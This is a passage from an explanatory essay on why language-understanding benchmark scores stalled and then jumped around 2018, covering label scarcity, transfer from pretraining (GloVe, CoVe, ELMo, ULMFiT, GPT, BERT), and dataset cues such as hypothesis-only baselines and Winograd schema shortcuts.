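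Dataset size does not explain everything, though. Chance accuracy is 33% on MultiNLI, which has three possible answers, and 50% on RTE, which has two. With 1,000 examples, BERT covered half the distance from chance to a perfect score on MultiNLI but less than a third of it on RTE, so it evidently learned more from each MultiNLI example. Some tasks also needed few labels. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question, BERT scored 85.7% with 500 examples. Nangia and Bowman suggest that BERT may have benefited from being pretrained partly on Wikipedia.

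The experiment probably overstates how many labels BERT needed, because some of BERT's trouble with small datasets came from too little training. Nangia and Bowman used the training settings from *BERT* (2018), which for these tasks are three passes through the data in batches of 32. On 500 examples, that is about 47 updates of the network. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) traces many failures on small datasets to problems with the training procedure, including vanishing gradients, which leave parts of the network almost unchanged early in training. It recommends 20 passes and a small, carefully adjusted step size.

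### Borrowing labels from another test

If BERT scored 70% on RTE because it had seen too few examples of entailment, examples from a different entailment dataset should help. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) tested this in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs* by training a pretrained network on all of MultiNLI before fine-tuning it on RTE. They called the extra step supplementary training on intermediate labeled-data tasks (STILTs).

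Training BERT on MultiNLI before RTE raised its score on the RTE test questions from 70.1% to 80.1%. On the development questions, its score rose from 70.0% to 83.4%, and it still reached 82.7% when Phang and colleagues used only 1,000 RTE examples. The other 1,500 RTE examples therefore made almost no difference once BERT had learned entailment from MultiNLI. The development scores are the best of 20 runs, so they are somewhat inflated.

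The kind of labels mattered as well as the number. Phang and colleagues also made 600,000 examples automatically by taking sentences from books and swapping words in half of them, for the network to tell real sentences from scrambled ones. Training BERT on these first lowered its RTE development score to 59.6%. The same training raised GPT's score from 58.1% to 66.1%, nearly as much as training on MultiNLI did. Phang and colleagues suggest that BERT had already been trained to make a yes-or-no judgment about pairs of sentences, while GPT had been trained only to predict words. If so, much of GPT's gain may have come from practice with the task format.

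Labelled data from other tasks helped LSTMs much less. The table combines test scores from Phang and colleagues with those of an LSTM that Wang and colleagues trained on all nine GLUE tasks at once. In that LSTM, only the word vectors were pretrained. ELMo, released in early 2018, is an LSTM pretrained as a language model.

| System | RTE labels only | With MultiNLI labels as well |
|---|---|---|
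| LSTM with attention | 51.9% | 58.4% |
| ELMo | 52.3% | 54.4% |
| GPT | 56.0% | 69.1% |
| BERT (larger version) | 70.1% | 80.1% |

If a shortage of labels had been the whole problem, the LSTM with attention should have improved about as much as BERT did, because it too had access to the 393,000 MultiNLI examples. It could learn from them, since it scored 74.2% on MultiNLI when trained on that task alone, but little of what it learned carried over to RTE. ELMo's small gain shows that not every kind of pretraining was enough either. BERT differs from ELMo in its use of a transformer, the amount of text and the method of pretraining, so comparing them doesn't show which of these made the difference.

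### A large training set that did not help

LAMBADA is the clearest case of a test on which progress stalled despite ample training data. The task is to predict the last word of a passage, which systems can learn to do from unlabelled text, and *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016) supplied 203 million words of it from 2,662 novels. None of the language models tested got more than 0.1% of the passages right, although picking a random capitalised word from the passage scores 7.3%. One of the models, an LSTM, had learned something from the text, since it could predict the last word of 21.9% of ordinary passages from the same novels.

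A simpler network was trained on examples even better suited to the task, about 9 million passages with the same form as the test passages, and scored 0%. But it ignored word order, so its failure is little evidence of what a better design could have learned. LAMBADA also excluded any passage whose last word was rated likely by one of four earlier language models, which made low scores for similar models almost inevitable. LAMBADA therefore shows that a large amount of training text was not enough for the networks of 2016, but it makes them look worse than they were.

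### How many examples a prompt is worth

After 2018, some models answered test questions with few labelled examples or none. GPT-2 scored about 71% on the Winograd schemas without using any labelled schemas. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could answer a new question given a handful of worked examples in its input, without further training.

These results raise the question of what labelled examples had been teaching pretrained models. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) measured part of the answer by fine-tuning RoBERTa in two ways. The usual way adds a new output layer, called a head, which starts from random numbers, so the model must learn what each output stands for from the examples alone. The other way turns the question into a sentence with a blank, called a prompt. For a yes-or-no question about a passage, the prompt asks for an answer based on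 the passage, and the model fills the blank with "yes" or "no", words whose use it learned in pretraining.

Le Scao and Rush trained both versions on 10, 15, 20 and more examples, up to the full dataset, and compared how many each version needed to reach the same accuracy. If the head version needs 1,000 examples to reach 75% and the prompt version needs 400, the prompt is worth 600 examples at that level. They averaged this difference over the accuracies that both versions reached to get a single figure for each test.

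A prompt was worth about 3,500 labelled examples on MultiNLI, 750 on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, and 280 each on RTE and Winograd schemas, though the Winograd figure is very uncertain. On WiC, a test of word meanings, prompts did worse than classifier heads.

Le Scao and Rush also replaced "yes" and "no" with random first names, so that the answer words no longer gave the model any information. On RTE, using the prompt then became a disadvantage, equivalent to having about 120 fewer training examples. On MultiNLI, nearly all of the prompt's benefit remained, which suggests that the model could learn what the names meant from the examples and still gained from the rest of the prompt.

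A prompt contains no new facts about rivers, suitcases or councillors. If it can replace 280 of RTE's 2,500 examples, then the model learned partly from those examples which question to answer and how to express the answer. A model can do without such examples only if it has already learned much of what else the task requires elsewhere.

### A cause or a condition

The shortage of labels was an obstacle for networks trained from scratch, but it cannot be the general cause of the low scores. Programs with handwritten rules needed few labels or none and also did badly, and LSTMs scored below 60% on RTE even when trained on hundreds of thousands of entailment examples.

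The number of labels a system needs depends on what it has already learned. With 5,000 MultiNLI examples, BERT scored 76.4%. The best LSTM that Wang and colleagues trained on that task, which used ELMo, scored 76.9% with all 393,000. Pretraining had made up for a training set nearly 80 times smaller. (Wang and colleagues did not tune their systems for each task, and the best pre-GPT result listed in *BERT* is 80.6%, so the true ratio is probably lower.) Small training sets are therefore better described as a condition under which earlier networks failed. Pretraining reduced the need for labels but did not remove it. In 2018, BERT still needed MultiNLI's labels to get from 70% to 80% on RTE, and it could not beat the majority-class baseline on WNLI with 634 examples.

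## The view that systems could not reuse what raw text teaches

If pretraining can replace hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, then the shortage of labels mattered partly because systems failed to use unlabelled text. Several research groups had argued this before BERT appeared. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues), which introduced GPT, started from the fact that raw text is abundant while labels for any particular task are scarce.

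Computer vision researchers already avoided this problem by training a network to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and reusing several of its layers for other tasks. McCann, Bradbury and colleagues (2017), in *Learned in Translation*, observed that language researchers typically reused only the lowest layer, which holds a vector for each word. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, objected that even the newer methods trained the main network from scratch for every task.

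By a rough count, the basic LSTM that Wang and colleagues trained on the GLUE tasks has 75 million parameters in its two layers, and they all started as random numbers. Fine-tuning the larger BERT for a task with two possible answers adds 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 new parameters. The other 340 million start from their pretrained values.

Between 2013 and 2018, researchers found ways to carry over more and more of a trained network:

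| Method | What it carries over | What the network first learned to do | What starts from random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (2013), GloVe (2014) | One vector per word | Relate words to their neighbours | The whole task network |
| CoVe (2017) | A two-layer LSTM, frozen | Translate English into German | The whole task network |
| ELMo (2018) | Two-layer LSTMs in both directions, frozen | Predict the next and the previous word | The task network and a few mixing weights |
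| ULMFiT (2018) | A three-layer LSTM, fine-tuned | Predict the next word | Two small layers |
| GPT (2018) | A 12-layer transformer, fine-tuned | Predict the next word | An output layer and separator symbols |
| BERT (2018) | A 12- or 24-layer transformer, fine-tuned | Fill in hidden words and recognise adjacent passages | An output layer |

### One vector per word

Word2vec, from Google, adjusts the vectors so that words that occur near each other in text have a high dot product and random pairs have a low one. GloVe, from Stanford, first counts how often each pair of words occurs close together, then fits vectors whose dot products match the logarithms of the counts. Both methods give similar vectors to words that appear near similar words, so a task network can apply what it learns from a training example about a sofa to a couch, even if "couch" never appears in the training set.

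McCann and colleagues trained the same network design on seven tests, once with random word vectors and once with GloVe vectors. GloVe raised the score from 82.3% to 87.7% on SNLI and from 65.4% to 76.0% on SQuAD, and the average gain over the seven tests was 5.9 points. Researchers had thus been reusing raw text for years before BERT, with large benefits. But they could not reuse anything about how words combine, because each word had the same vector in every sentence.

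### Vectors that depend on the sentence

McCann and colleagues produced word vectors that vary with context by training an LSTM to read English sentences as part of a system that translated them into German. They chose translation because a translator has to preserve the content of the whole sentence. They discarded the half that wrote German, froze the English half, and ran sentences from other tasks through it. The LSTM's output for each word is that word's context vector, or CoVe. They attached it to the word's GloVe vector and passed both to a new task network.

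Trained on the largest translation dataset, about 7 million sentence pairs, CoVe raised the GloVe scores on the same seven tests by an average of 1.5 points. The gain was 3.5 points on SQuAD but only 0.2 on SNLI. Vectors for short sequences of letters, which contain no information about context, added 2.1 points on SQuAD by themselves. When Wang and colleagues later added CoVe to their LSTM, the GLUE average barely changed, and the MultiNLI score fell from 70.3% to 64.5%.

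Translation also requires sentences that people have already translated. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, needed only raw text for ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models). They trained one LSTM to predict each word from the words before it and another to predict each word from the words after it, on about 30 million sentences. Each has two layers. For word *k* in a sentence, this gives three vectors: **h**ₖ,₀, which does not depend on the context, and **h**ₖ,₁ and **h**ₖ,₂, which join the outputs of the forward and backward LSTMs at each layer. ELMo combines them into one:

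**ELMo**ₖ = γ (s₀**h**ₖ,₀ + s₁**h**ₖ,₁ + s₂**h**ₖ,₂)

The weights s₀, s₁ and s₂ are positive and add up to 1, and γ scales the result. The task network learns these four numbers from its labelled examples, while the language model stays fixed. (In most cases Peters and colleagues had first trained the language model a little further on the task's text, without the labels.)

GloVe represents every use of a word with one vector, so its nearest neighbours for "play" include "game", "football" and "multiplayer". ELMo's language model gives "play" different vectors in a sentence about baseball and a sentence about Broadway, and the closest matches to each vector come from sentences that use the word in the same sense.

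Peters and colleagues added ELMo to an existing type of network for each of six tasks and left the rest of the network unchanged:

| Task | Without ELMo | With ELMo | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.1 | 85.8 | 25% |
| SNLI | 88.0 | 88.7 | 6% |
| Finding who did what to whom | 81.4 | 84.6 | 17% |
| Grouping mentions of the same thing | 67.2 | 70.4 | 10% |
| Tagging names in news text | 90.2 | 92.2 | 21% |
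| Rating film reviews on five levels | 51.4 | 54.7 | 7% |

The learned weighting of layers contributed little to these gains. On SQuAD's development set, the network scored 80.8 without ELMo, 84.7 with only the language model's top layer, and 85.2 with the learned mixture.

ELMo also reduced the need for labeled data. On the task of finding who did what to whom, a network with ELMo and 1% of the training set did about as well as one without ELMo and 10% of it. Training on raw text also appeared to produce better vectors than training on translation. When Peters and colleagues used the frozen vectors to identify a word's sense in a sentence, ELMo's language model scored 69.0 and CoVe, which was trained on translation, scored 64.7. Always choosing the sense that WordNet lists first scored 65.9. ELMo's LSTMs were also much larger than CoVe's, so the training data may not explain the whole difference.

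### Fine-tuning the whole network

Howard and Ruder wanted to avoid training a new network for each task. Their method, ULMFiT (Universal Language Model Fine-tuning), keeps the entire language model and continues to train it on the task. Others had tried this with little success, which Howard and Ruder blamed on the training procedure. A language model fine-tuned on a small dataset tends to overfit, and large early updates can erase what it learned in pretraining, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

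ULMFiT has three stages:

1. Train a three-layer LSTM to predict the next word in 103 million words of Wikipedia.
2. Continue the same training on the text of the task, such as film reviews, without using the labels.
3. Add two small layers that output an answer, and train on the labelled examples.

In the last stage, training changes only the top of the network at first, then includes one more layer after each pass through the data. Each layer also learns at 1/2.6 the rate of the layer above it. Howard and Ruder expected the lower layers to contain the most general information about language, which the network should keep.

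On IMDb, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, ULMFiT with 100 labelled examples did as well as a network trained from scratch with 1,000. When Howard and Ruder also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews in the second stage, it did as well as a network trained from scratch with 10,000. On news articles sorted by topic, training from scratch took 20 times as many labelled examples to match ULMFiT, and 50 times as many when ULMFiT also used unlabelled articles.

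Their ablations also indicate which text helped. The table gives error rates on validation examples. Here, their runs "without pretraining" are assumed to have left out Wikipedia but kept the second stage.

| Text used before the labels | Film reviews | Question types | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.93% | 13.36% | 6.81% |
| Wikipedia only | 6.99% | 6.38% | 6.09% |
| The task's own text only | 5.63% | 10.67% | 5.52% |
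| Both | 5.00% | 5.69% | 5.38% |

The film reviews are long and numerous, and training on them helped more than training on Wikipedia. Wikipedia accounted for most of the improvement on the question-type dataset, which has only about 5,500 short questions, too little text to learn much English from. This is consistent with the networks having lacked general experience of language as well as exposure to the subject.

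*Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* reports somewhat worse IMDb results from rerunning the published code. More importantly, Howard and Ruder tested their method only on sorting single texts into categories. They thought that entailment and question answering, which require comparing two texts, might need new ways to pretrain and fine-tune.

### GPT and BERT

GPT used the same basic procedure on those harder tasks, with a transformer in place of the LSTM. OpenAI's *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018) called it "a combination of two existing ideas", transformers and unsupervised pretraining. GPT learned to predict the next word in a collection of books totalling about 800 million words. For a task with two texts, such as a premise and a hypothesis, the transformer received them as a single sequence with a separator between them.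 Attention could then link words across the two texts, so no special network was needed to compare them.

Because GPT predicts the next word, each position can use only the words to its left. In "the bank of the river", the vector for "bank" cannot depend on "river". Simply removing this restriction would make training pointless, because the network could copy the word it was supposed to predict from the input.

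BERT avoids this by hiding the words it has to predict. From each passage, the training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random. If *M* is the set of chosen positions, *xᵢ* the original token at position *i*, and *x̃* the altered passage, training minimises

L = −Σ_{i ∈ M} log p(*xᵢ* | *x̃*)

In words, the network should give each original token a high probability, given everything that remains visible on both sides.

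In a passage of 500 tokens, the program picks 75 to predict. It replaces about 60 of them with a mask symbol, replaces 7 or 8 with random tokens, and leaves 7 or 8 unchanged. The mask symbol never appears during fine-tuning, so a network that only had to produce good vectors at masked positions might produce poor ones elsewhere. With this mixture, any visible token might be wrong and might need predicting. The precaution mattered little for fine-tuning. In *BERT*, masking all the chosen tokens gave 84.3% on MultiNLI, against 84.2% for the standard mixture.

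BERT's second pretraining task is to judge whether one passage follows another in the original document or comes from elsewhere. The training program can generate these pairs automatically, with half of each kind.

### The gains on GLUE

GLUE's average score allows a comparison of most of these methods:

| System | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| Average of GloVe vectors, with a classifier | 58.9 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 63.9 |
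| LSTM with GloVe and CoVe | 64.0 |
| LSTM with ELMo | 66.4 |
| LSTM with ELMo and attention, trained on all nine tasks together | 70.0 |
| GPT, June 2018 | 72.8 |
| BERT (larger version), October 2018 | 80.5 |
| Best system, May 2019 | 83.9 |
| People | 87.1 |

The human estimate and the May 2019 score come from Nangia and Bowman. The best system at the time was a fine-tuned variant of BERT.

Most of ELMo's benefit came from one task, CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical. Adding ELMo to the basic LSTM raised the CoLA score from 15.7 to 35.0, which accounts for 2.1 of the 2.5 points it added to the average. The task suits a network trained to estimate which word sequences are likely. On RTE and QNLI, which both require comparing two texts, adding ELMo lowered the score. The rise from 66.4 to 70.0 came mostly from training on all the tasks together, which shares labels among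 them.

The table also makes GPT look worse than it was. On WNLI, no trained system had beaten the 65.1% scored by always giving the most common answer. Wang and colleagues therefore gave their own systems 65.1%, and BERT's developers submitted the most common answer for every question, but GPT's average included its actual, lower score. *BERT* also gives an average without WNLI, in which an LSTM with ELMo and attention scores 71.0, GPT 75.1, a version of BERT the same size as GPT 79.6, and the larger BERT 82.1. On this measure, GPT improved on the ELMo system by 4.1 points, the BERT of equal size added 4.5, and making BERT three times larger added another 2.5.

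### What made the difference

GPT and the ELMo system differ in several ways at once, including the type of network, the pretraining text and whether the pretrained part can change during fine-tuning. The difference between BERT and GPT is easier to analyse, because BERT's developers kept the smaller version close to GPT's design and then removed its new features one at a time:

| Smaller BERT | MultiNLI | MRPC (same meaning or not) | SQuAD (F1) |
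|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.4 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| Without the adjacent-passage task | 83.9 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| Also restricted to reading left to right | 82.1 | 77.5 | 77.8 |
| The same, with a new two-way LSTM on top | 82.1 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

Reading in both directions added 1.8 points on MultiNLI and about 10 on SQuAD. Part of the SQuAD gain comes from the task format, because a left-to-right network must judge whether each word starts the answer before seeing what comes after it. Adding an LSTM that reads both ways removes most of this handicap, raising the score to within 3 points of the two-way network.

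The left-to-right version of BERT resembles GPT but was trained on four times as much text, because BERT's pretraining added Wikipedia to the books. Both models scored 82.1% on MultiNLI, BERT's left-to-right version on the development questions and GPT on the test questions. The two sets seem similarly hard, since the complete smaller BERT did about equally well on both. On MultiNLI, then, the additional text alone brought no visible gain, and the new pretraining tasks account for nearly all of BERT's lead over a GPT of the same size.

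Size mattered more than either of those tasks. With three layers, BERT scored 77.9% on MultiNLI, barely above the 76.9% of the best LSTM with ELMo. Six layers raised this to 81.9%, twelve to 84.4%, and 24 wider layers to 86.6%. After enough pretraining, larger models could improve without more labeled data. The score also rose from 79.8% to 87.8% on MRPC, which has only about 3,600 training examples and which a large network might be expected to overfit.

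It is less clear that Howard and Ruder were right to consider fine-tuning the whole network essential. BERT's developers also tried freezing BERT and feeding its vectors to a new two-layer LSTM, much as Peters and colleagues had used ELMo. For tagging names in news text, this scored 96.1 on the development set, compared with 96.4 for fine-tuning and 95.7 for ELMo. But Howard and Ruder got a much worse result when they trained only the last layer of ULMFiT. Its error rate in classifying questions by type was 16.1%, compared with 13.4% for a network trained from scratch. Freezing seems to work if a capable task network is added on top and learns its job from the labels. Fine-tuning removes the need for that extra network.

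### A break or the largest of several steps

With equal size and without WNLI, BERT's gain over GPT on GLUE was about as large as GPT's own gain had been four months earlier. BERT's official lead of 7.7 points in average score makes it look like the largest of several advances, but that figure combines the effects of a new pretraining method, a threefold increase in size and the different treatment of WNLI. On SWAG, a 2018 test in which a system picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence, GPT's gain was much larger than BERT's. *BERT* lists 59.2% for a network with ELMo, 78.0% for GPT and 86.3% for the larger BERT.

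By the end of June 2018, anyone following the field could have read that pretrained language models improved six different tasks, cut the number of labels needed by a factor of 10 or more, and set a new record on GLUE. Howard and Ruder had predicted that better language models and more varied text would raise scores further. OpenAI hoped its result would encourage others to try the idea on larger and more diverse datasets.

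There was no such warning on the tests with the fewest labels. GPT scored below the best earlier result on RTE (61.7%) and below the majority-class baseline on WNLI. On RTE, four years of better ways to reuse text, from GloVe to GPT, produced almost no improvement before BERT's jump in October.

Word vectors alone had added more than 10 points on SQuAD before 2018, so the claim that systems could not reuse raw text is too strong for those years. A narrower claim fits the evidence better. Until 2018, researchers could reuse what text teaches about individual words but had only weak ways to reuse what it teaches about words in combination. This narrower claim still leaves out the role of model size. A three-layer BERT had the right training objective, billions of words of text and full fine-tuning, but did little better on MultiNLI than an LSTM with ELMo.

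## The view that the tests did not measure understanding

The explanations based on missing knowledge, scarce labels and unused text all assume that the scores measured understanding, which some researchers doubted. A test that repeats one kind of short question with fixed answers may be solvable without understanding, and people who work on it for long enough will probably find a way to do that. If so, a period of flat scores followed by a jump shows only when somebody found one.

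### Warnings from before the jump

Critics doubted that the Winograd Schema Challenge would measure understanding even when programs still scored close to chance. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in an email to Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, that the challenge would produce "new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for solving schemas but no progress on understanding. He liked Winograd's original sentence but considered it one type of example among thousands. He thought a prize would attract engineers looking for tricks, because the larger problem of understanding language was too daunting.

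Kocijan and colleagues reprint this email and report four other objections:

- Ed Hovy said in April 2011 that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge.
- Craig Boutilier asked the challenge's authors in 2012 to imagine that a program had passed. Would that alone convince them that it was intelligent?
- Charles Ortiz was one of several researchers who suggested in 2013 that programs should have to explain their answers.
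- Dan Weld argued in 2015 that researchers would learn to game any narrow test without advancing the field.

Hovy's prediction came true almost literally. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he and his colleagues reached 72.5% on the 273 standard questions in May 2019. The organisers never adopted the suggestion about explanations, because they saw no clear way to grade them.

Hofstadter was right that a program could pass the test without settling the larger problem, but less right about how it would do so. He expected programs to rely on tricks for one narrow kind of question. The network that reached 90.1% had been trained on about 40,000 similar questions, which fits his prediction. But the kind of pretraining it had received also improved results on tests unrelated to pronouns.

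Saba (2018), in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, objected to one of the first gains from language models. He claimed, without testing it, that a model would assign similar probabilities to a sentence whether it used "because" or "although", even when the change reverses the answer. He also raised the problem of pronouns that refer to something not named in the text. If Dave wants to be a guitarist because "it" is a great sounding instrument, "it" is the guitar, but the word "guitar" does not appear. This example shows a limit of the challenge as well as of the method, since every schema names both candidates.

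### The proxy argument

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's three original authors, accept that the critics were right. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A test is a proxy if people treat success on it as evidence of some larger ability. It is a good proxy only if the gap between the two is small.
2. The challenge's authors used schemas as a proxy twice. They inferred that a program that solved them would have a reasonable amount of common sense, and that it could also act intelligently, much as Turing's test requires.
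3. By the end of 2019, programs solved more than 90% of the standard schemas.
4. Those programs did not have reliable common sense, and they were not intelligent in Turing's sense.

Both inferences therefore fail, and the authors concede that they "turned out to be false".

They attribute the error partly to the assumption that machines would have to solve schemas the way people do, and partly to the narrow range of the questions. Only one schema involves reasoning about what people know about each other's beliefs, none raises an ethical question, and hardly any deal with crafts such as knitting. Even a program that solved every schema by genuine reasoning would have shown common sense only in the areas the schemas cover.

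Step 4 has the weakest support. Kocijan and colleagues cite nonsensical answers from language models of around 2020 and failures of vision systems and robots, but most of these systems are not the programs that solved the schemas. A direct check would be to ask a program that resolves the trophy sentence which objects fit in which containers, using a task other than pronoun resolution. Kocijan and colleagues suspect that a fine-tuned model might be able to use this information only to resolve pronouns, but they do not test this.

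The concession also applies only to programs that succeed. If a program with common sense would solve Winograd schemas, then a program that cannot solve them either lacks common sense or cannot apply it to the question. The defeat of the challenge does not affect that inference. The years of flat scores may therefore be better evidence about common sense than the later jump in scores, although a low score can also result from the task format, as it did on WNLI.

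Some researchers hold the stronger view that no result of this kind could show understanding. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts this if "meaning" is the relation between language and the world outside it. But he points out that by this definition a translation program works without meaning even if it has learned from text to build a detailed model of the situation in each sentence. The argument therefore gives no basis for predicting test scores and cannot explain why they stayed flat or why they rose.

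### Entailment without the premise

Researchers can check whether a test has shortcuts, and entailment data made this easy, because nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText on the hypotheses alone, using it as a simple classifier based on the words and word pairs in a text. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) did the same with an LSTM on ten datasets.

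| Dataset | Majority-class baseline | fastText, hypothesis only | LSTM, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, familiar genres | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

(The LSTM's MultiNLI scores are for the development questions.)

The classifiers succeeded by using cues, which are regularities in a dataset that give away the answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Poliak and colleagues looked for them by computing, for each word *w* and label *l*,

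p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*)

which is the share of hypotheses containing the word that have that label. "Nobody" occurred in 52 of the SNLI hypotheses they counted, and all 52 were contradictions. "Sleeping" occurred in 108, of which 88% were contradictions. Most of SNLI's photographs show somebody doing something, so a worker in a hurry can contradict almost any caption by writing that nobody is there or that the person is asleep.

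Workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose, which created another cue. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was selling them to help provide for her family. Such additions make sentences longer, and half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral. The instructions may have encouraged workers to add purposes, because the sample neutral caption described puppies running "to catch a stick".

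Each of these words is rare, so fastText's 67% comes from many small cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still finds "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" among the strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) finds such cues in entailment pairs written by language models too, so crowdworkers' haste cannot be the only cause.

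Poliak and colleagues' LSTM, which saw only the hypotheses, did no better than the majority-class baseline on four of their ten datasets. One of the four recasts Rahman and Ng's pronoun problems as entailment, and the LSTM scored 49.95% on it. The hypotheses may still contain useful information. For example, a person who knows about dogs can reject "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves" without reading the premise. A stronger model might beat chance in the same way, so a high score without the premise can reflect either knowledge of the world or a quirk of the dataset.

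### How much earlier systems relied on cues

To test whether full systems used these cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into Easy questions, which fastText answered correctly without the premise, and Hard questions, which it got wrong. The best of the three pre-BERT networks they tried scored 93.4% on SNLI's Easy questions and 72.7% on its Hard ones. On MultiNLI's familiar genres, it scored 87.6% on Easy questions and 64.1% on Hard ones.

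"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concluded that most of the networks' success came from the Easy questions. This is true but not very informative, because two thirds of SNLI's questions are Easy and any accurate system would get most of its correct answers from them. The 21-point gap between Easy and Hard accuracy is better evidence that the networks relied on cues, although some Hard questions may simply be difficult or badly labelled. However, the Hard questions are the ones fastText got wrong without seeing the premise, so a system that gave the same answers as fastText would score 0% on them. A network that scores 72.7% must be using the premise much of the time.

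The networks of 2017 trained on the same questions as BERT and used the same cues. Cues can explain why a score overstates what a system understands, but not why pretrained transformers scored so much higher than those networks.

### Do stronger models find subtler cues?

One reply is that better learners find cues that weaker ones miss. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) provides the best evidence. It studied a test in which each question gives a claim and a reason, and the system picks the assumption that connects them. For instance, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

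BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. Given only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason, it still reached 71%. An LSTM's best runs scored 59% with the full question and 58% with only the assumptions. The strongest single cue was the word "not", but it barely helped on the test questions. It applied to 77% of them and was right 52% of the time, so a system that used it and otherwise guessed would score about 52%. BERT must have used something else, and Niven and Kao found that it relied on "not" less than the simpler networks did. When they balanced the test by adding a copy of each question with the claim negated and the answer reversed, BERT's best score fell to 53%.

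SWAG shows a similar pattern. Its builders generated wrong endings with a language model and kept those that classifiers of the time mistook for real ones, which removed many of the cues that older systems could find. The best older network in *SWAG* (2018) scored 43.6% when given only the endings. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT scored 74.8% under the same condition.

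| Test, and the part shown | Chance | Earlier networks: part | Earlier networks: whole | BERT or RoBERTa: part | BERT or RoBERTa: whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, hypothesis | 33% | 69.0% | 89.3% | 70% | 91% |
| SWAG, endings | 25% | 43.6% | 59.2% | 74.8% | 86.7% |
| Argument test, assumptions (best runs) | 50% | 58% | 59% | 71% | 77% |

(The argument test's earlier scores are the LSTM's. One earlier system, which had first trained on entailment data, averaged 71% on whole questions.)

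On SWAG and the argument test, the score from part of the question rose about as much as the score from the whole, as one would expect if the new models' advantage came from finding cues. On SNLI neither rose much. When Zellers and colleagues hid the context of each SWAG question and scrambled the words of each ending, BERT still scored 60.4%, so much of its success came from word choice. They call such models "rapid surface learners". Yet BERT needed only 64 training examples to beat the 59% that the best earlier network had reached with the full training set. It could hardly have learned the dataset's quirks from so few examples, so it must have learned something useful in pretraining, whether about which events are plausible or about how people write.

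The reply works less well for Winograd schemas, where the jump was larger. Trichelair and colleagues identified 37 of the 273 standard questions that a program could answer by simple association. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program could choose the roof just because roofs are repaired more often than trees. A program that got all 37 right and guessed on the other 236 would score about 57%.

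Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, used a fine-tuned RoBERTa to search for less obvious cues. The model scored 89.7% on the full sentences, 60.7% when both candidate nouns were deleted, and 64.9% when it was given only the clause containing the pronoun. The schemas therefore contain cues, but about 25 points of RoBERTa's score depended on the rest of the sentence. Elazar and colleagues also attribute the apparent progress to factors such as training on large sets of similar questions and a scoring method that gives credit for solving only one sentence of a pair.

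A defender of this view could answer that RoBERTa used cues spread across the whole sentence, which no test on part of the sentence would detect. But if any regularity counts as a cue, that answer fits every possible score, so the defender also needs to make a prediction that could turn out wrong.

### Keeping the cue and changing the answer

If someone edits a question so that the cue stays the same but the correct answer changes, a system that relies on the cue will repeat its old answer, while one that uses the whole question will switch.

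In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) rewrote only the premises of 300 SNLI questions that a system could answer without the premise or by simple word patterns. One hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she walks an ox through a lush green field, so the answer is contradiction. In the new premise, an ox carries her through the Sahara, so the answer becomes entailment.

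RoBERTa, with no further training, answered 73% of the edited questions correctly, compared with 91% of ordinary SNLI questions. A system that always followed the cue would have scored close to zero. RoBERTa scored lowest, 42%, when the answer changed from neutral to entailment, so cues still misled it at times. A classifier based on word patterns scored 16%, but that comparison is unfair because Srikanth and Rudinger had used the same kind of classifier to select the questions. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the method to more tasks and found that some models still rely on part of the input, depending on the task and dataset.

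Explaining the jump would also require testing the networks that came before BERT on the edited questions. If pretrained models had gained mainly by finding subtler cues, their lead should shrink once the cues point to the wrong answer, whereas it should persist or grow if they had gained by using more of the question. Bowman collected figures for SQuAD that come close to this comparison. On the ordinary questions, the smaller BERT's F1 was 87, against 81 for a leading system of 2017. When misleading sentences were added to the passages, BERT scored 64 and the older system 39, so the lead grew from 6 points to 25. This is evidence against subtler cues being the main source of BERT's gain on SQuAD, though the added sentences exploit only one kind of weakness.

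## Textual entailment scores from 2005 to the present

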